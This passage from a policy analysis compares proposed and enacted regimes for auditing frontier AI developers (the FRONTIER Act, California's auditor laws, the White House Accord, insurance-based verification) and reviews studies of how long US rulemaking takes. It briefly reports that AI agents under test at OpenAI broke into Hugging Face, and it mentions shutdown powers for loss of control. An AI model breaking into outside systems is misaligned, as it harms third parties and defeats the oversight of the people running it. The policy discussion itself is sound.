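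The deadlines then run one after another. The last column below is an illustration based on the bill becoming law on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary taking six months to license the first IVO.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Illustrative date |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary issues licensing rules | 180 days after enactment | 30 June 2027 |
| Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client | None | End of December 2027 |
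| Very large developers retain an IVO | One year after that licence | End of December 2028 |
| IVO submits its first report | Six months later | End of June 2029 |

The fixed periods add up to about two years, not counting licensing, which has no deadline and requires more technical judgement from the government than any other step. In the example, the first report arrives two and a half years after enactment, by which time developers would have released several generations of models.

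These dates are deadlines, so everyone could act sooner. A developer could hire an IVO on the day the IVO gets its licence, and the IVO could report within weeks. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments. The longest fixed period is the year developers have to hire an IVO, and Congress could shorten it without making any rule harder to write.

Other parts of the bill would take effect sooner. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and retain compliance auditors within a year of enactment. The emergency power needs no regulations and would take effect immediately. For the first two years or more, the Secretary of Commerce might therefore have the authority to shut down a model without a licensed auditor's report to base the decision on.

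The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no later action in September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's auditors without compulsory audits

California has enacted legislation, but it is much more modest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, this made California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

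SB 813 lets an organisation ask the state to designate it as an IVO, a voluntary credential which signals that it has the expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405 creates a register, and from 1 January 2029 nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without joining it. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so the register mainly covers compliance audits.

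Registered auditors would have to follow fairly strict independence rules. They could not take a job where a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also could not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had been responsible for its subject at the client within the previous 12 months. They would have to keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

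Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires any developer to have an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, told reporters that the industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but both laws still allow developers to do so. SB 53, a separate California law from 2025, requires certain frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but the other two laws do not require them to hire anyone to verify what they publish.

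Developers have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the audit counts as ordinary evidence, like the certificate that the water-cooler manufacturer shows to the court, but it doesn't settle the case. This is much weaker than the protection from lawsuits in the early version of SB 813. It seems a sensible amount of trust to place in a profession that hardly exists yet, but it may not persuade a developer that expects an unfavourable report.

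The laws also let evaluators work under contract to the companies whose products they evaluate. Bauer-Kahan herself pointed out that this can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

### Faster deadlines and a plan for compulsory oversight

Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed up their implementation. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria and application procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to complete the preparatory work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. Mondaq reports that the order brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

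The order does not change the date when registration becomes compulsory, 1 January 2029. The agency has to get the register ready by the end of 2027, but auditors can work without registering for another 13 months. Even with the faster deadlines, California would need almost eight months from the signing of SB 813 just to publish its application criteria, and more than two years from the signing of AB 1405 to make registration compulsory. Developers would have no duty to be audited during this period.

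The same order asked the agency to recommend stronger laws by 16 November 2026. The agency had to consider whether large frontier developers should host IVOs inside their laboratories for periodic audits, and whether IVOs should verify the frameworks and risk assessments that developers already have to file. It also had to consider whether frontier models should have a "kill switch" that an IVO would regularly test. Under one of the order's options, private bodies would have both judged which standards were adequate and verified companies' documents against them.

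The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended a different approach. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the recommendations on 18 November, describes a plan in which the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

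This division is clearer than in the FRONTIER Act, because a public body would decide what is safe enough and the IVO would check whether a model meets that standard. It would also be slower unless California found a quick way to write and update its standards. Detailed standards would require the state to go through rulemaking again, while broad ones would leave IVOs to decide most of what the standards meant when they designed the tests. The report suggests drawing on national and international standards, which would save some drafting if suitable ones existed.

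Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the four experts who advised on the report. Some of it resembles her regulatory market, including licences that the state can revoke when an auditor lacks independence or skill. But it departs from her market by suggesting that California consider having officials assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Auditors would then no longer compete for clients, which would remove both the reward for better methods and the temptation to be lenient.

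Developers would still pay the auditors, plus a surcharge on the auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, it would slightly widen the price gap between thorough and superficial audits, which is at odds with the purpose of a safety law.

As in the federal bill, the state would keep the emergency power. Officials could order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The recommendations also go beyond auditing. The state could limit how far companies use AI to develop more powerful AI, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

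None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, and it could take up new bills from 7 December 2026. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised to follow through, according to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. (Rob Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan.)

The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party auditing, or incident reporting. This would block both compulsory audits and the 48-hour deadline. SB 813 and AB 1405 might largely survive, because they mostly regulate auditors. The bill doesn't list the shutdown power, so it is less clear whether that would survive. In early December Wiblin wrote that, from what he was hearing in Washington, Congress was very unlikely to override state AI laws before its new members took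 their seats. His account is second-hand, but it fits the lack of recorded progress on the bill.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It has no licensing, regulator or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

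Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The external auditor would assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is close to a compliance audit. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was operating as intended.

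The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. Hadfield and Clark objected to this kind of industry standard-setting. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

The accord's great advantage is speed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the target dates that the White House announced after meeting with the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aimed for their board committees to meet by the same date.

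If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows more than two years before the first IVO report. The accord is faster partly because it skips two steps that take time under the bill: deciding who is competent to audit a frontier developer and what counts as adequate safety. The companies could hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls were in place. Those auditors may still do useful work, and their experience could help a future regulator write licensing rules. But the public would have little way of knowing how demanding the audits were, and a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

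The table compares the schemes on the points where they differ most.

| Scheme | Who must be audited | What the auditor judges | Who pays | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Large frontier developers, every year | Whether the developer followed its own framework | The developer, but not according to the result | Publication of a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Very large frontier developers, at least every six months | Whether safeguards keep catastrophic risk below the model's benefits | The developer retains the IVO; regulations would govern its funding | Recommendations and a report to government; referral to the Secretary of Commerce if danger is imminent |
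| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California law) | Nobody | Mainly compliance with state law; designated IVOs can also review safety risks | Usually the company under audit | Evidence that a court can consider |
| California's November 2026 recommendations (not law) | Major developers of advanced AI, continuously | Whether the developer meets standards set by the state | The developer, plus a surcharge; the state might choose the auditor | Unredacted findings for regulators, who could order a shutdown in an emergency |
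| White House Accord (voluntary) | The companies that signed, by their own promise | Whether the company's controls work as it intends | The company | A report to a committee of its board |

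## The cases for public examiners, for insurers and for waiting on standards

The FRONTIER Act and California's plan would both rely on government-licensed private auditors. Some critics would rather have government staff examine the models. Others would give the job to insurers, who lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. Part of the software industry objects that California is building an auditing regime before the standards it needs are finished.

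### Why the state might examine AI itself

A government examiner can use information that a private firm may never see. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a terrorist group is stuck on one step of making a pathogen. An examiner with a security clearance could test whether a new model helps with that step, but an auditor without clearance wouldn't know to run that test.

The test results are sensitive too. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen (a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency), Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Giving several private auditors that access would create several such targets.

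The state can also compel companies to cooperate. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies grant access at their discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A legislature could make them admit government examiners, but it could also make them admit private ones, as the FRONTIER Act would.

The accountability argument for public examiners is harder to answer. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and voters can remove a government but not an auditing firm. Public examiners also have no clients who could take their business elsewhere.

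Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposes such a scheme (ARI, 2026). The federal government would examine each developer from the outset, checking that the developer follows its safety framework and that the framework is adequate. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

### Which assessments should be public

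Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for a general rule in nine existing auditing regimes, eight American and one European. The industries include aviation, medical software, nuclear power, radio devices and accounting. From these cases they derived a three-step logic for deciding who should audit:

1. **Criticality.** How badly could outsiders be hurt, how uncertain are the risks, how costly is it to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive is the information? If the answers point to high criticality, the auditor should be a public body or a specialist that a public body appoints.
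2. **Efficiency.** Who has the staff, expertise and access to do the work, or could build them up? A large volume of audits that need no sensitive information favours private firms.
3. **Suitable auditors.** Which type of auditor fits those needs? Besides public bodies and their appointees, the options are auditors chosen by the company and the company's own staff.

How much a public body should be involved can differ between two tests of the same model. A multiple-choice benchmark is cheap and fairly standardised, and an auditor can run it without seeing the model's inner workings. Stein and colleagues would leave such benchmarks, along with most audits of a company's governance and security, to a private market under public oversight. But they want a public body directly involved when specialists need deep access to a model to find out whether it can help with a biological weapon.

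This evidence supports public examination for the most dangerous capabilities, which are also the main subject of the FRONTIER Act's private assessments. However, Stein and colleagues recorded who audits in each industry but did not measure how well the audits work. The regulator's heavy involvement in aviation might also reflect history or politics as much as good design.

They also could not determine how critical AI is. They scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors that included criticality and market concentration. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged about 2.7 and radio devices averaged 1.4, while advanced AI averaged anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9. At the low end, AI would resemble the cybersecurity of power grids, where the public body needs fewer than 30 staff for this work. At the high end, it would score above nuclear cybersecurity. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can follow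 the same three steps and choose different auditors.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US would need hundreds of public examiners if AI is as critical as aviation or nuclear power. The federal bodies in their study have about 1,800 people working on aircraft and 1,200 on medical devices. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. They call these estimates rough and base them on the size of the AI industry in 2024.

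### What the public institutes can do now

The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Department of Commerce. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments. All five major US developers take part, but voluntarily, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

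The center's skills have not given it much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the center as only peripherally involved when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In April the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. By November it had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Paying 200 examiners $50,000 each would use all of that $10 million and leave nothing for computing.

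The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of a government department, has more than three times as many staff as the American center, according to Transformer. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities it found. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute has no regulatory powers of its own, so it cannot order a developer to fix what it finds. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

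The EU has more legal power. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models and fine their providers. Since June 2026 a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has supported this work, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). If a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, the panel can issue a "qualified alert", which triggers the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider.

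### How supporters of licensing reply

Supporters of licensing answer that elected governments would still choose the goals. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes this arrangement as pairing public accountability with private technical rigour. Hadfield and Clark's argument about pay also applies, since a public institute would have to recruit its examiners from the same small pool as developers do.

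The American center's troubles give them another argument. Accountability to voters is weaker if voters can't see the findings, and an administration that employs the examiners can keep their reports secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House also had not released the voluntary framework for testing models that it finalised in August 2026. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish redacted versions of private auditors' reports, which would be harder to suppress.

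The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that requiring government sign-off before release would create a bottleneck and invite political capture. This is a good argument against such a requirement, but a weaker one against public examiners who test models without delaying their release, as the British institute does.

Private auditors could also get access to secrets. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with the necessary clearances inside the intelligence community could use threat information to improve the tests without writing them. Auditors would still need secure facilities for the most sensitive results, but the government would not have to do all the testing.

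Supporters have more trouble showing that licensing requires much less public expertise. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said an earlier draft of the federal bill was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In Stein and colleagues' figures, public bodies that mainly oversee private auditors employ far fewer people on the task than those that audit directly, which gives the supporters' case some support. But the bodies that oversee private auditors work in less critical industries, where auditors' mistakes do less harm. A licensing office for frontier AI would need more staff than these bodies have, and its staff would have to understand the tests.

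### Insurers with their own money at stake

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that private experts should assess AI but objects to developers choosing and paying them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the issuers of the securities they rated. He would require developers to carry liability insurance and leave verification to the insurers.

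Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $10 billion of cover. An insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so it expects to pay out an average of $100 million a year and charges $130 million. If the true chance is 5%, the average payout is $500 million a year and the insurer loses an average of $370 million. If the insurer overestimates the risk, a better-informed competitor can offer a lower price and take the client. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to find out the true risk before it signs.

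The insurer could hire the same specialists as an auditing firm, or pay an independent evaluator. It would also keep watching the developer, because its money is at stake for as long as the policy runs, and it could make cover conditional on fixing a problem. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil argues that neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe, but they would still need some idea of how much damage a model could do in order to choose the minimum.

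Insurance might keep pace with AI fairly well, because insurers can respond to changes without a new regulation. Commercial liability policies usually last a year, and Weil would have them cover the developer's operations as a whole, so that ordinary model updates need no new policy. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk.

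Insurers have supported private safety testing before. Fire insurers backed the founding in 1894 of what became Underwriters Laboratories, because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the people it could hurt, so they demand safety. The office water cooler only partly fits this explanation, since an employer buys it and a worker may get the shock. In that case, OSHA's rule creates the demand for certification. With frontier AI, many potential victims are neither customers nor employees, so customer demand will do little to keep an auditor strict.

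The Institute for Law & AI makes a related point about fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money on every house it covers, so it has more reason than any one owner to invest in fire safety.

#### Losses too large to insure

The main problem is a catastrophe that causes far more damage than the policy covers. Suppose the same developer's model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $100 million a year. But the policy pays at most $10 billion, so the catastrophe adds only $1 million a year to the insurer's expected costs, which is too little to affect the premium much. An insurer that promised to pay the full trillion would go bankrupt if the catastrophe happened.

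Weil acknowledges this. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and he accepts that no private pool of capital could cover a loss of that size. Insurers could probably cover the lower end of what the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic, which starts at $1 billion of property damage, but not the worst cases. There are several proposals for closing the gap:

- Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage from a catastrophe that any one of them causes, much as US nuclear operators do for reactor accidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that developers would then monitor each other, and might set up a mutual insurer as many large American law firms have.
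- The government could share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism. The US terrorism programme caps payouts at $100 billion a year, less than 1% of the COVID-19 figure, though Congress could choose a higher cap for AI.
- Trout (2024) proposed a mandatory government programme in which developers pay a fee for each training run according to its risk.
- Developers could issue catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggested. Investors put up the money in advance, receive regular payments, and lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

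These schemes would raise more money for victims, but some would not preserve the incentive that makes insurers attractive. If taxpayers cover the worst losses, an insurer has little reason to study them. A government agency that prices the risk needs the expertise that Weil wanted the state to do without. Weil would keep public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums do not reflect, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

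Weil's best reply is that the same precautions often prevent small and large losses. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Better containment would have prevented that break-in and might also prevent something much worse. The argument is plausible for containment and for security against theft, but less convincing for a danger such as help with a biological weapon, which may not cause smaller insured losses first.

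#### Would insurers do the job?

Some insurers already sell cover for AI errors, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. But AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. Weil responds that insurers have priced new risks before, including satellites and nuclear reactors, by charging more when they were unsure. Higher premiums for uncertainty would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to evaluate.

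Insurers' record on cyber risk gives less reason for confidence about how they will use that power. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers learned to price cyber risk without learning to verify their clients' security. Insurers also struggle to see which AI models their clients use and whether those clients have the controls they claim. This analysis concerns businesses that use AI. A law could give insurers better access to the few companies that develop frontier models, but paying for losses does not by itself make an insurer a competent examiner.

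Supporters of licensing use this gap to argue that verifiers should come first. One argument for the FRONTIER Act, published in Fortune (2026), was that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification could provide one. Weil partly agrees, since he thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add insurance. The dispute is mostly about who hires the verifier. An insurer wants to know about hidden risks before it sells a policy, while a developer might prefer that its auditor not find them.

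### Auditing before the standards exist

Unlike the water-cooler laboratory, an AI auditor may have no settled standard to test against. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, opposed California's two bills partly for this reason. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it argued that the bills would create California's own regime for auditing and standards while national and international AI standards were still developing, and could make regulation more fragmented.

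Moving too early could cause problems beyond duplicated paperwork. If California approves one set of methods and international bodies later choose another, developers may have to pass two different audits, and auditors may defend the methods they have already invested in. A certificate based on a poor test could also be worse than none if it leads customers or officials to stop looking for problems.

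Researchers with no obvious stake in lower compliance costs share part of this concern. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law for listing obligations without stating the prerequisites for third-party audits and other requirements. Nguyen and colleagues note that frontier assessment is not yet a settled science. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and a certificate issued for one version may no longer apply after an update.

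The objection is fairly weak against California's two laws as signed, both of which OpenAI supported. They compel no audits, and auditors need not register until 2029, so standards have time to develop. The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, under which an auditor would have to judge whether safeguards are adequate even though there is no agreed way to measure them.

Supporters of licensing reply that waiting for finished standards means waiting indefinitely, because AI will have changed again by the time the standards are ready. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law.

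Good standards may also come from practice. Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies learned from continued access to information, which led to more standardised guidelines and eventually to more auditing by private firms. This weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't clearly favour private auditors, because the public bodies gained experience before they delegated, which is also the order ARI proposes.

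Certification can begin without claiming too much. Nguyen and colleagues, who do not want the open questions to cause delay, would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, and would state that early results are provisional. Connecticut chose a pilot under a spring 2026 law, which Weil describes, that lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations over several years. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not shield them completely.

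### Audits that protect companies more than people

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT's criticisms apply even if the standards are ready.

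Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even an honest, competent audit can achieve little if the law directs it at the wrong thing.

The CDT also warns of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A moat forms when a large company can afford a requirement that keeps smaller rivals out. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this because only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed auditor. Smaller companies could still face pressure if customers came to expect certificates from them too.

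Capture is harder to rule out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to TNW. METR read the agents' messages using a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. This shows how dependent an outside investigator can be on the company it investigates, though not that METR was lenient with OpenAI. A public institute with a small budget might have to accept similar help.

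Most industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, such as discrimination in hiring or lending. Supporters of licensing can reply that a narrow mandate is easier to carry out, and that regulatory markets could also cover fairness, as in Hadfield and Clark's facial-recognition example. But the FRONTIER Act does not require its auditors to assess fairness. Nguyen and colleagues expect people to distrust an evaluator that ignores their worries, such as jobs and privacy. They would set aside money to assess effects on rights.

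Miranda Bogen, who founded the CDT's AI Governance Lab and previously led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them up. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would not directly order a developer to follow its auditor's recommendations. A public examiner without enforcement powers, such as the British institute, has the same problem.

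### Where the positions part

The disagreements come down to these questions of fact:

- Can a public agency recruit enough skilled examiners, and can they report unwelcome findings without political interference?
- How much does a good assessment depend on secrets that the government cannot share with private auditors?
- Do auditors stay honest when the companies they assess choose and pay them, a question that field experiments in other industries have tested?
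- Do the precautions that reduce insurable losses also prevent the catastrophes that no insurer can pay for?
- Can auditors already tell adequate safeguards from inadequate ones, or do they need agreed standards first?
- Could a government write and update those standards quickly enough itself if it reformed its rulemaking?
- Do companies change their behaviour after an audit if nobody can order them to?

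## Is rulemaking too slow for frontier AI?

Supporters of licensed auditors generally assume that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. Researchers who have measured how long American rules take disagree about whether rulemaking is slow at all. Some find that a binding technical rule takes more than seven years, others well under two. Much of the disagreement arises because they studied different rules and started measuring at different points in the process.

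### Seven years for a safety standard

The longest times come from OSHA, the workplace regulator in the water-cooler example. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 and found that they took an average of seven years and nine months. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, for scaffolds on construction sites, took 19 years.

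GAO started counting when OSHA first publicly announced work on a standard, usually by requesting information or publishing an advance notice. From then, OSHA took an average of about 54 months to propose a standard and another 39 months to finalize it. These averages probably understate how long OSHA takes, because GAO could only time standards that OSHA had finished. For example, OSHA started work on a silica standard in 1997 and did not issue it until 2016.

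Standards completed in the 1980s took an average of 70 months. The average rose to 118 months for those completed in the 1990s, then fell to 91 for those completed in the 2000s.

When GAO asked officials and outside experts why OSHA standards took so long, many blamed procedure. Consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months, and a survey of industry practice takes at least a year to develop and get approved by the White House budget office. OSHA must also show that each affected industry can comply, technically and financially. Its staff and contractors visit workplaces to find out, but generally only where the employer lets them in. Courts also require "substantial evidence" for an OSHA standard, a stricter test than most agencies face.

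Politics was another reported cause of delay at OSHA. The officials who run the agency typically stay for about three years, and their successors tend to change its priorities. In the late 1990s, OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to a single ergonomics standard instead of the usual five, which took attention away from several other standards. OSHA also lacked good scientific data on some hazards.

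These explanations are informed opinions rather than measurements. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* reports that GAO's Revae Moran could not say why the scaffold standard took 19 years, because the reasons were "not documented anywhere".

Other agencies are often faster. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 randomly selected major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had completed between 2006 and 2008. The rules took just over four years on average. They took just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about three at the Department of Transportation, about five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and seven at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

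As GAO pointed out, sixteen rules are too few to represent the whole government. But one of them is relevant to AI because it covered a new and dangerous technology. The Department of Transportation took slightly less than two years to write safety requirements for private human space flight.

### Most rules finish much sooner

Many legal scholars believe that American rulemaking has "ossified". They mean that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that agencies can no longer issue necessary rules in a reasonable time. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, noticed that few people had tested this belief on more than a handful of rules.

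In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected the Department of the Interior's notice-and-comment rules from 1950 to 1990, more than 2,700 of them. The department manages national parks and other public land and protects endangered species. Supporters of the ossification thesis usually say ossification began in the mid-1970s, so Yackee and Yackee compared rules proposed up to 1975 with those proposed later.

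Rulemaking did slow down. In the earlier period, the department finalised about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them. In the later period, it finalised about 65% within a year and took roughly two years to reach 90%. But fewer than 1% of all the rules took five years or more. The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. It did not abandon proposals more often, and it showed no clear sign of switching to informal announcements to avoid the rulemaking procedure.

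The extra time may have led to better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency now had to answer public comments. A typical rule from 1959 only stated that the agency had considered all relevant matters.

Yackee and Yackee had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in a study of 14,495 non-routine rules begun across the whole federal government between 1988 and 2006. *In Search of Slowness* (2012), an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, reports that agencies finished most of them well within two years of the proposal. Rules that went through White House review finished sooner, after allowing for budgets, deadlines and other differences. Review was associated with extra delay only for the few rules that had already got stuck for other reasons. Agencies may work harder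 on rules that the White House is watching, so this does not prove that more review would speed up rulemaking.

State governments may not be ossified either, which matters for California's plan. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and found evidence that state agencies issue many rules despite similar constraints.

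Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the Interior study started counting too late. Courts may reject a rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it well enough or did not identify the data behind it, so agencies do much of the work before they publish anything. Pierce cited a study of 90 EPA rules by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, in which the agency spent an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it.

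Pierce also thought that Yackee and Yackee had misunderstood the claim. In his view, agencies can issue routine rules quickly, and only the hundred or so rules a year with high stakes and strong opposition are ossified. He admitted that nobody had studied enough of those rules to produce statistically reliable findings.

### Why the counts disagree

The table shows how much the samples and starting points differ.

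| Rules counted | Counting starts | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 58 significant OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | 93 months on average |
| 16 major or significant rules from four agencies, 2006–2008 | Agency's estimate of when work began | Just over 4 years on average |
| 90 EPA rules | Before the proposal | About 5.5 years on average |
| Interior Department rules proposed 1976–1990 | Publication of the proposal | About 65% within 1 year, 90% within 2 |
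| 14,495 non-routine federal rules begun 1988–2006 | Publication of the proposal | Most well within 2 years |

The 16 rules GAO studied show how the measured length of rulemaking depends on the starting date, because GAO recorded both when agencies started work and when they published the proposal. Agencies finished 10 of the 16 within two years of the proposal, but only 6 within two years of starting work. On average, they spent about 2.6 years before the proposal and 1.6 years after it, so counting from the proposal leaves out more than half of the time.

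The count could start even earlier, when the legislature passes the law. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* measured the time between a statute giving an agency new authority and the agency's first draft rule, and found that agencies routinely take years, sometimes decades. This is arguably the most relevant measure for AI, since Congress has yet to pass a law like the FRONTIER Act. But an agency may take decades because it has more urgent things to do, so this measure doesn't show how fast it could write a rule if it tried.

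The starting date explains only part of the gap. OSHA's standards still took an average of 39 months after the proposal, much longer than most Interior Department rules. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences between the agencies and the difficulty of their rules. Within the Interior Department, for example, the Fish and Wildlife Service finalised virtually all its ordinary rules within a year, but it did so for slightly under 60% of its endangered species rules, which are often controversial and can depend on complex science.

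Pierce is therefore right that a large sample can hide a few very slow rules. But he goes too far when he suggests that most of the Interior rules took six to eight years. He gets this figure by assuming that the department divided its time before and after proposing a rule in the same proportion as the EPA did for its air-pollution rules. He says himself that most rules are uncontroversial and quick, so there is little reason to think that an agency spends years preparing them.

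A rule on what counts as adequate safety for a frontier model would almost certainly be hard to write. It would affect some of the richest companies in the world, the science is unsettled, and somebody would probably sue. If Congress gave the job to an agency like OSHA without a deadline, the rule seems more likely to take four to eight years than one or two. A rule on how to report incidents would be much easier to write.

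### Europe's AI Act

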